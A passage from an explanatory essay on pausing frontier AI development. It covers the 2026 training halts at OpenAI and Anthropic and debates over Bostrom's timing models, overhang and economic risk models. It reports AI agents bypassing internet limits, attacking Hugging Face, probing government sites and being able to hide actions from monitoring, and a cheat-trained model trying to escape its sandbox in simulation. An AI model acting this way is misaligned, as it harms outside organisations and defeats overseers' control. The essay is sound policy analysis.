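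The company made these pauses in response to internal danger signs, before anyone outside it had been harmed. They suggest that a developer with good monitoring can stop early and with fairly little disruption. But Anthropic says some flawed environments still got through, and suspects they contributed to the incidents that followed.

To test that suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded or allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted setting and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment supports pausing to repair flawed training environments, since the flaws can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. It does not show that these repairs would be enough to prevent misalignment, which Anthropic says has other causes too.

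Something like the third step of coordinated pausing also happened over the summer, though nobody had agreed to it. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to investigate its tests. Anthropic found incidents involving its own models and paused some of its work. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have found the problem much later.

Supporters of pacing welcomed the pauses but wanted more. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon called them a possible success for the employees' letter and added, "Next time let's do it proactively." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized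 actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

### OpenAI's September pause, and when it ended

OpenAI's next halt was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed the company's limits on internet access. OpenAI permanently stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the fix and done further security testing.

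The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, people outside the company could reasonably have believed it was still not training its best models.

Even the length of the pause is uncertain. OpenAI counts 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, the day of the incident. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision to halt development on or just after 25 September, within hours of a separate disclosure about OpenAI's agents. If that is right, the wider halt lasted about six days.

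During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. This is good evidence that the pause made its systems safer than they had been on 20 September.

The evidence that they were safe enough is weaker. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

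The September incident also suggests that a stopping rule can fail even inside one company. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity that triggered its most serious kind of alert, unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI may not have classed this alert among the most serious, but the confusion is still worrying because a future model might do much more in two hours than this one did.

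### The six-week delay

Anthropic's November announcement came closer to what Roon had asked for. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one had caused the delay to pretraining. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

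Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he says his group's model probably understates the effect slightly. By his estimate, the delay achieves much less than Anthropic's 14-day wait could.

Lifland and Amodei could both be right. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the training run may start later but produce a better model, which would explain why Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is so low. But that estimate measures lost progress in AI capabilities, whereas Amodei wanted time for security and alignment work. More than 100 people can do a good deal of that work in six weeks. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mostly on what they finish before January.

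Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay itself. The November start date was an internal plan, and companies often miss such dates for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes a disclaimer about timelines, and it neither contradicts Amodei's account nor commits the company to the January date.

### From voluntary pauses to compulsory ones

In 2023 Pichai was asked why he could not email his engineers and tell them to stop. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted large training programmes, continued to serve customers, and then restarted the training. This suggests that a chief executive can do roughly what Pichai was asked about, at least for part of the work and for a few weeks. Any argument that frontier training is technically too difficult to interrupt now looks weak.

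Pichai's other point, that competitors would carry on, is still a good one. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", although it gives no figure. The direct costs of the summer were modest for a company reportedly preparing a trillion-dollar share offering. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used between $4 million and $15 million worth of compute to investigate the attack, and its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers. A halt lasting a year would cost far more.

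A more basic weakness of voluntary pauses is that the company decides when it has done enough. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after weeks of security work, and had to stop again less than a month later. It may have restarted too soon, though a careful regulator might have missed the same gap. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Lifland thinks there are "many huge problems" with letting governments block AI models, but he prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on the public's behalf.

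These cases may be a poor guide to how a compulsory pause would go, because they include only halts that the companies chose to make. Nolan notes that the two companies now seem to be competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers to each other. A company with less to gain from looking careful might fight a compulsory pause in court or hide its training.

The 2026 halts also did not test whether inspectors could catch a company that cheated. OpenAI had little reason to evade a pause that it could end whenever it liked. Under a moratorium, it would need someone else's permission to restart and would have a strong reason to describe forbidden training as something else. But a moratorium that also stopped its competitors would remove much of the pressure to restart early. Two weeks without reinforcement learning at one company is very little evidence of which effect would be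 stronger.

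## The case against a pause

People oppose a pause for different reasons. Some think superintelligence would save so many lives that delaying it would be a disaster, while others doubt that anyone is close to building it. Some fear the power a government would need to stop research, or suspect the motives of companies that call for restraint. Others say the debate distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Many also fear that China would take the lead, that computing power would build up and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended, or that the pause would never end. Some of these objections conflict, since a pause could only delay the benefits of superintelligence if it can be built.

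### Lives lost while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to convince people that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yet his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case against a long delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

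His simplest model considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

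which holds for any x below about 97 percent. That startling figure comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

A second model asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk:

best wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m<sub>0</sub> + r) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)].

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m<sub>0</sub> before superintelligence (2.5 percent in the model) and m<sub>1</sub> afterwards (0.07 percent). If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

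| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 15.5 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.8 years |

The falls are proportional, so a 10 percent fall takes a risk of 20 percent down to 18 percent after a year. Waiting gains little when safety research is slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. The top row changes a great deal if people care somewhat less about the distant future. With a discount of 3 percent a year, the best choice in the model is never to launch if the risk is 50 percent and safety research makes no progress.

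Suppose there are 8 billion people, launching today carries a 20 percent risk, and a successful launch would end nearly all ordinary deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay.

| Choice | Deaths while waiting | Expected deaths from AI | Total | Total loss if 100 billion future lives also count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, at 20% risk | 0 | 1,600 million | 1,600 million | 21,600 million |
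| Wait a year, risk falls to 18% | 62 million | 1,429 million | 1,491 million | 19,491 million |
| Wait a year, risk falls to 19.8% | 62 million | 1,572 million | 1,634 million | 21,434 million |

If only people alive today count, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The last column adds an invented number of people who would never be born if everyone died. The delay is then worthwhile even in the bottom row, and lowering the risk by about 0.05 percentage points would be enough.

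Bostrom's model also assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which is about three times the real rate, since 62 million deaths a year is less than 0.8 percent of 8 billion people. He chose that rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most people alive today are fairly young and unlikely to die soon. The model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay. With the real rate, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less because today's population would age in the meantime.

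Lost economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry than lost lives. Each extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, whereas extra years of life keep much of their value. Bostrom cites work by the economist Charles Jones, who found that society could tolerate far more risk from AI if AI also reduced death rates. Much of the case for speed therefore depends on AI's potential to improve medicine.

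### Which people count

Bostrom says he leaves future generations out of these models. In 2003 he calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. That result is compatible with the models because it addresses a different moral question, in which future lives count.

Some opponents of delay reject the earlier approach altogether. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to giving extinction a moral weight in decisions about AI that people do not give it when they think about housing, medicine or even war. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that most people care mainly about their living family and friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. Another replied that almost any politician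 would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily, and added that Bostrom's reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out one part of a more complicated picture and does not endorse the view as a complete ethics.

Superintelligence might protect future people from other dangers, so counting them does not settle whether a delay is worthwhile either. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, such as engineered diseases. Suppose those other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk. A ten-year delay would then have to lower the risk from AI by more than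 about one percentage point to be worthwhile.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He doubts in *Full speed ahead!* that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a good objection to a handful of companies deciding for everyone, but waiting also needs a justification. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, and a healthy majority could vote for a delay that many of these people would not survive.

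Supporters can also design a pause that gives up fewer of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let people keep using existing models and would exempt medical AI that its inspectors judged safe. Bostrom's own reasoning supports this approach. He says that if some other advance were about to slow ageing by 90 percent, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people could expect to live that long. But nobody knows how much specialised AI could slow ageing without becoming dangerous itself.

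Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AI is about as capable as people, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. His proposal is fairly close to Plan A, although Plan A's pause lasts five years. He disagrees much more with Krueger and PauseAI, who want to stop now.

### Doubts about the danger

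Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered the 2023 letter in an online discussion that April. Both thought human-level AI was a long way off. LeCun supported regulating products but saw no reason to slow research. He thought it was too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had a design for it yet, just as nobody could design a seat belt before there were cars.

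Their views have changed little. In 2025 Ng told start-up founders that human-level AI was overhyped. LeCun thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, so he left Meta at the end of that year to found a company that takes a different approach. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. He argues that people want power because of how they evolved, and that engineers need not build the same drive into machines.

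Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the sceptical case more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They would prepare for accidents and misuse by making society more resilient. In their view, drastic restrictions meant to prevent an AI takeover would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, partly by concentrating control of it.

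In 2026, OpenAI's results in mathematics and METR's findings on AI-assisted research at Anthropic made it harder to believe that progress will be slow. These results don't prove that language models will lead to superintelligence, since a system can excel at mathematics and programming and still lack abilities that people take for granted. But AI that speeds up AI research may help its developers work out how to add those abilities.

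Those who fear AI reply that a machine can be dangerous without a desire to dominate. A system with almost any goal will do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a small example, because the agents broke into another organisation's systems while working on a test. A sceptic can answer that the companies were simply careless. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, mentions both explanations for the year's hacking incidents without choosing between them. Carelessness would be easier to fix, but it gives little reason to trust the same companies with more powerful systems.

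Amodei takes the danger seriously but also distrusts this argument. In a passage Haggstrom quotes, he stresses "how difficult it is to predict AI behavior from first principles". Haggstrom agrees that reality is complicated but thinks Amodei should give the public a concrete explanation of why the predictions would fail in a way that is good for people. Amodei's point weakens any claim that disaster is certain, but it gives much less support to the claim that disaster is unlikely, because unpredictable behaviour could also be worse than expected.

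Sceptics have more reason to oppose some proposals than others. If LeCun is right that superintelligence is far away, a law that banned only superintelligence would hold back very little AI development for many years. Scher and colleagues' treaty would stop ordinary progress and would probably restrict LeCun's own search for a better approach. Its supporters therefore need evidence that superintelligence could come soon enough to justify those restrictions, and calling the treaty a sensible precaution is not enough.

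### Who gains power

To stop AI research, a government has to know who is doing it and be able to punish them. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, countries could not fund, teach or publish some kinds of computer science. Ng wrote in 2023 that letting governments pause technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. Bostrom fears that strong enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that a pause might exempt national security, and that the most advanced work would then move to the military, where the public would see less of it and officials might misuse it more easily.

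Supporters of a halt answer that a race to superintelligence could concentrate power even more. They can also limit the enforcers' powers. Bostrom acknowledges that an international ban with effective verification might keep the work from moving to the military. But some countries might run secret programmes, and preventing that would take tight enforcement around the world. These dangers are hard to compare because governments would hold the enforcement powers immediately, while nobody has yet built superintelligence.

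Critics also fear that the largest companies will write rules that suit them. If complying with a safety rule costs $10 million a year, Anthropic can easily afford it, but a start-up may have to close. Ng has accused large technology companies of exaggerating the risk of extinction to win rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Karpf similarly argues that Amodei has consistently supported only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Chinese critics see the same motive at the level of countries. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a state newspaper, said Amodei's plan would uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

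Legislators can partly avoid the problem by exempting small developers from some or all of the rules, as Lieu's bill and California's SB 53 do. A halt differs from a safety rule because it costs the leading companies most, since investors are paying for models that do not exist yet. But the treaty's cap could also protect those companies from competition, because they could keep selling models they had already trained above it, while a newcomer could not legally train a rival model. Supporters of a halt have said little about this advantage, although a government could reduce it by regulating prices or making the companies share their models.

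A warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also work as advertising, and the timing of Amodei's September essay made people more suspicious. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, had made a profit two quarters in a row, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

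Alberto replies that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any. He thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and that a chief executive who has to please investors can still care about other things. Earlier in the year, Haggstrom had the opposite worry, that Amodei would race ahead without asking anyone's permission, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Guessing at Amodei's motives does little to settle whether AI development should be limited, since Scher and colleagues, PauseAI and Sanders want stricter limits than he does and have no shares to sell.

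The suspicion is more useful for deciding who should enforce the rules. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. Karpf would rather rely on the state, and cites an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. This puts him at odds with those who fear a powerful regulator. Someone who distrusts both the companies and the government will find it hard to support any enforceable pause and to say who should prevent a disaster.

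### Harms that AI is already doing

The 2023 letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by four researchers, who objected within days. They were Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face. In a joint statement, they said the letter's talk of powerful digital minds was hype that drew attention away from what companies were already doing. They listed exploitation of workers, mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic text and images, and concentration of power in a few hands.

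They agreed with some of the letter's requests, including watermarks for synthetic media, but wanted rules that made companies reveal their training data and take responsibility for what their products did. A halt on larger models would have done little about most of the harms they listed, because companies could have kept selling the models they already had. The sexual images that users made with Grok, for example, came from a product already on sale.

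Bender repeated the criticism with the sociologist Alex Hanna in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse are selling the same story, that the technology is all-powerful and inevitable. Companies benefit from both versions because investors want a share of anything that powerful. But a danger can be real even if a company exaggerates it, and the incidents of 2026 did harm organisations.

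Supporters of a pause reply that governments can deal with both kinds of harm, as the 2023 letter asked them to. There is also some experimental evidence that warnings about extinction do not distract the public from immediate harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that people who read such warnings became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

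The experiments measured the public's worries, but Gebru and her colleagues were also worried about what institutions do. A legislature has limited time, and a committee that spends a month on superintelligence may not address data rights or working conditions. But fear of catastrophe may also bring AI attention it would not otherwise have received. Sanders and Casar tried to combine the two causes by campaigning against both the power of technology companies and the danger of extinction. Their bill would not itself raise data workers' pay or remove fake images, so people who care mainly about those harms would still need other laws.

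## Whether extra time would make AI safer

By the calculation above, if only people alive today count, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The actual reduction is the chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed minus the chance if dangerous AI arrives a year later. Nobody can measure either chance, and people who disagree about pauses often assume very different figures.

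The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative example in which AI, at full speed, takes 18 months to get from fully automating programming to beating top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75 percent chance that AI takes over along the way. The group supposes that American limits on risk could cut that chance to around 40 percent without giving China the lead. It thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, so the example implies a drop of about 35 points with about a year of extra time. Some of the drop would come from safer designs and better monitoring rather than from the extra time. But even if the example exaggerates the benefit fifty times over, the year would still pass the 0.6-point test.

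A delay could also make AI less safe. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would raise the chance of catastrophe, partly because it would weaken safety research and make later progress more sudden.

### Why the date matters

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. According to The Indian Express, he would spend the time on running operations better, alignment, testing, and working out what happens inside models.

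Amodei is persuasive about alignment experiments. Nobody in 2023 could have studied how a swarm of agents comes to attack another company, because no model could do it. But the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted regulators, auditors and shared safety protocols, and people can set those up without a powerful model to experiment on. He now counts more time for public deliberation as "surely a good thing", which it would also have been in 2023.

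A better reason to doubt the value of an early pause is that some of the time gained may be lost later. The AI Futures Project expects that slowing down early would delay automated programming but do less to lengthen the more dangerous period that follows.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who thought AI was dangerous, none of whom defended the simple six-month halt in the letter. One alternative was a "surgical pause", which would begin just before AI became dangerous and last nearly as long as the careful developers' lead. If China were two years behind, the West would stop for slightly less than two years.

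Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI development aggressively today, but they are confident that doing so would be good once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Waiting for it is risky because AI may pass a more dangerous milestone before everyone agrees that it has reached the first. The group therefore wants to start with moderate slowing now, so that governments and companies can practise.

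### One year or many

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland wants many, even after accounting for what he calls the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by how much time political support would allow. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and action by the US government one to three. A leading company using only its own lead might have two to nine months, in which it would quickly hand safety work over to AI, even if the arrangement was "janky". Amodei's year or two would roughly require US government action, while Lifland's many years would require strong international cooperation.

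Amodei and thezvi differ because they disagree about where the danger comes from. Amodei writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ...", and that the right choices can make them very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this "the operational excellence theory of alignment". Thezvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

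Engineers could remove much of the danger in a year if most of it comes from careless training and weak security, but a year of repairs might barely reduce it if the cause is that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals. The summer's incidents fit either explanation, because the companies found many careless mistakes but also found that their models would exploit those mistakes.

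### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Belrose argues that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, so researchers have to watch an AI misbehave, correct it and try again. A pause in 2023 would have left them testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well". She also thought alignment and capabilities were almost inseparable, so stopping work on one would hold back the other.

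She cites the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI to study. She thinks many of the theories they produced turned out to be useless or misleading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading group of that period, later said its own efforts had failed.

Others in the debate disputed her history and her optimism. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Filan argued that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had got some things right, including roughly the direction that alignment research later took. Several people objected that a model might behave well towards those who control it while secretly having other goals, so GPT-4's good behaviour proved little. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* called the claim that alignment research needs larger models "suspect".

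The events of 2026 support Belrose's view that stronger models teach researchers more, since GPT-4 was too weak to do what OpenAI's agents did in July, but they count against her view that alignment was going well. They also weaken her case against a pause today, because researchers would spend it studying models whose failures they have only begun to understand. If current models really are an almost endless gold mine for research, researchers will not exhaust them for a long time, and Amodei's own argument supports a longer stop than he wants. People who think research needs the next model should explain what researchers can no longer learn from the current ones.

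### How overhang builds up

Belrose's other main objection was overhang, the unused potential that accumulates during a pause. It builds up in four steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power developers use to train it and how efficiently their methods use that power. Researchers call the product of the two "effective compute".
2. A halt stops developers from training stronger models, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving methods.
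3. The strongest model that developers could train therefore improves, while the strongest one they have trained stays the same.
4. When the halt ends, developers use everything that has accumulated, and AI abilities jump.

Belrose assumed that chip performance per dollar would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. It would then grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. According to Astral Codex Ten, a short pause might slow the search for better methods very slightly and would not slow hardware at all, so the pause would replace gradual progress with "one giant jump".

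Belrose's figures cover only better chips, but developers have also bought more chips and improved their methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the efficiency of methods grows threefold, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, or about 3.9-fold (the square root of 15) over six months. The table gives the possible jump for halts of different lengths.

| Length of halt | Compute and methods both keep growing | Only compute grows | Only methods improve | Only the price of chips changes, at Belrose's rate |
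|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3.9-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |
| One year | 15-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Two years | 225-fold | 25-fold | 9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Five years | about 760,000-fold | 3,125-fold | 243-fold | 4-fold |

The largest figures are unrealistic because companies would be unlikely to keep multiplying their training hardware by five every year while the law stopped them from using it. Scher and colleagues also use the threefold rate for methods, which attributes about two-fifths of the total growth, measured in doublings, to methods. That share is close to the guess in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* that software drove about half of AI progress over five years.

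Both growth rates describe the years before AI did much AI research, and METR's finding about Anthropic suggests they may now be too low. If effective compute were growing at double its old pace, a six-month halt would allow the 15-fold jump that used to take a year.

### A sudden jump, but not a higher level

Overhang does not make AI more capable than it would have been without the halt. In the example, developers who never stopped would have the same 3.9-fold increase by the same date, but they would have reached it gradually, perhaps by training a model every two months with 1.6 times the effective compute of the previous one. Developers who stopped would skip the intermediate models and reach the final one somewhat later, because they would still have to train it.

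So a halt gives researchers six more months with the first model but no time with the two in between. Belrose thinks this is a very bad trade. She attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps, because developers can use a well-tested AI to help align its successor only if the successor is modestly stronger. The trade looks better if the intermediate models would have been replaced too quickly for anyone to learn much from them.

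A government can shrink the jump by also limiting research or the supply of chips during the halt. After a six-month halt, the jump falls to 2.2-fold if research stops along with training, and to 1.7-fold if research continues but the chip supply is frozen. Scher and colleagues' treaty would restrict both. Limits on chips alone could become less effective as AI takes over research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, expects roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers, even if compute stops growing.

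Regulators could also lift the restrictions in stages, so that developers would have to train the intermediate models after all. Belrose replied that developers would still advance faster than they would have without a pause, and she doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause but takes overhang seriously. It warns that if a long international agreement collapsed, a great deal of compute could be left as "dry tinder". Its *AI 2040* plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would destroy both sides' chips.

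### Looking for overhang in other technologies

If overhang is common, there should be past examples of it. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which something external stopped a technology from advancing, its main ingredient kept improving, and the technology then jumped back towards its old trend. It found no good example (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*).

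The land speed record came closest to catching up after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Nobody made much more progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years, but they never quite returned to the old trend, and progress soon stopped again. Building record-breaking cars was also a hobby on which people spent relatively little, so a jet engine could sit unused for years, which is hard to imagine for AI chips.

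Optical cables fit the expected pattern better on a graph, but their progress paused for a technical reason, because the next generation needed three improvements at once. The American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 did impose a pause from outside. AI Impacts found no usable figures for production costs before and after the ban, but people drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that costs fell suddenly.

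A commenter on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as an example. The treaties restrained shipbuilding while aircraft improved, and by the commenter's count the strength of the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold during the Second World War. The post's author found that the available tonnage figures were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. Countries also build warships because they are at war, so the carriers are weak evidence of overhang.

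AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and talented people leave a field that may stay closed, and suppliers slow down when they lose a major customer. The last reason may not apply to some 2026 proposals. If companies had to stop training but could sell the freed compute, they would have good reason to keep buying chips, which they could later use for training. A pause designed to keep AI companies profitable might therefore produce a jump, even though history suggests that pauses do not normally do so.

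### Economic models of speed and risk

Economists have asked more generally whether slower technological progress makes catastrophe less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it usually doesn't. Their argument depends on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Goff (2025) explains. A state risk, such as nuclear war, recurs every year that society stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes with inventing something new and disappears once the invention is established.

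A simple formula gives the idea. If society has a distance D to travel, moves at speed v, and faces a yearly risk h(v) at that speed, then the total risk is roughly

h(v) × D ÷ v.

In this invented example, the journey takes ten years at normal speed, with a risk of 1 percent a year.

| How yearly risk depends on speed | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (state risk) | 20% | 10% | 5% |
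| In proportion to speed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| With the square of speed | 5% | 10% | 20% |

In the first row, hurrying is safer because society spends less time in danger. In the second, speed affects only the timing of the risk. Slowing down helps only if going faster raises the yearly risk more than proportionally, as in the third row. The paper makes the same point in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), and adds that the safest speed is still above zero as long as any state risk exists.

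Trammell and Aschenbrenner have another reason to favour speed: they assume that richer societies will spend more on safety. Their result fails if policy is bad enough or if acceleration itself creates enough danger. In the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner, writing alone, concluded that eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if a larger economy brings much more risk and research soon yields less and less.

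The 2024 result is about speeding up all technology together, including vaccines and safety research. A pause in frontier AI would slow one technology and leave safety research running, so the result is not a good argument against a short pause. It is more relevant to a halt of several decades, which would also delay any help AI might give against other dangers. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubts that wealth brings safety, because countries may build dangerous technology out of fear of their rivals no matter how rich they are.

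In Charles Jones's 2024 model, society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. The best length of time depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones treats the danger as unaffected by research, so his model cannot show whether a delay would reduce it.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, also writing in 2024, find that society should adopt a new technology gradually, assuming it learns about the technology's risks over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Their model covers the use of a technology rather than its invention, but it comes closest to Amodei's argument because both depend on people learning something during the wait.

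### How quickly safety research produces results

The security repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn show that engineers can use even a short delay well, but not how much the repairs lowered the chance of catastrophe.

Understanding the risks themselves may take much longer. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, wrote that a mature understanding "could easily take decades". He concluded that companies should try rough safety measures early and improve them as they learned. He made that estimate before AI was doing much of the research at AI companies.

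In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models getting out of control from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express. The rating is a judgement, and it may have risen partly because the company had learned more about its models. Still, the increase suggests that protections were improving more slowly than the models were becoming dangerous.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI has sped up the company's work. If AI speeds up safety research similarly, a year now contains more of it than a year did in 2023. But if AI doubles the speed of both safety and capabilities research, their relative progress stays the same. A waiting period that exempts safety work would let a new model help with safety research before it helps with capabilities research.

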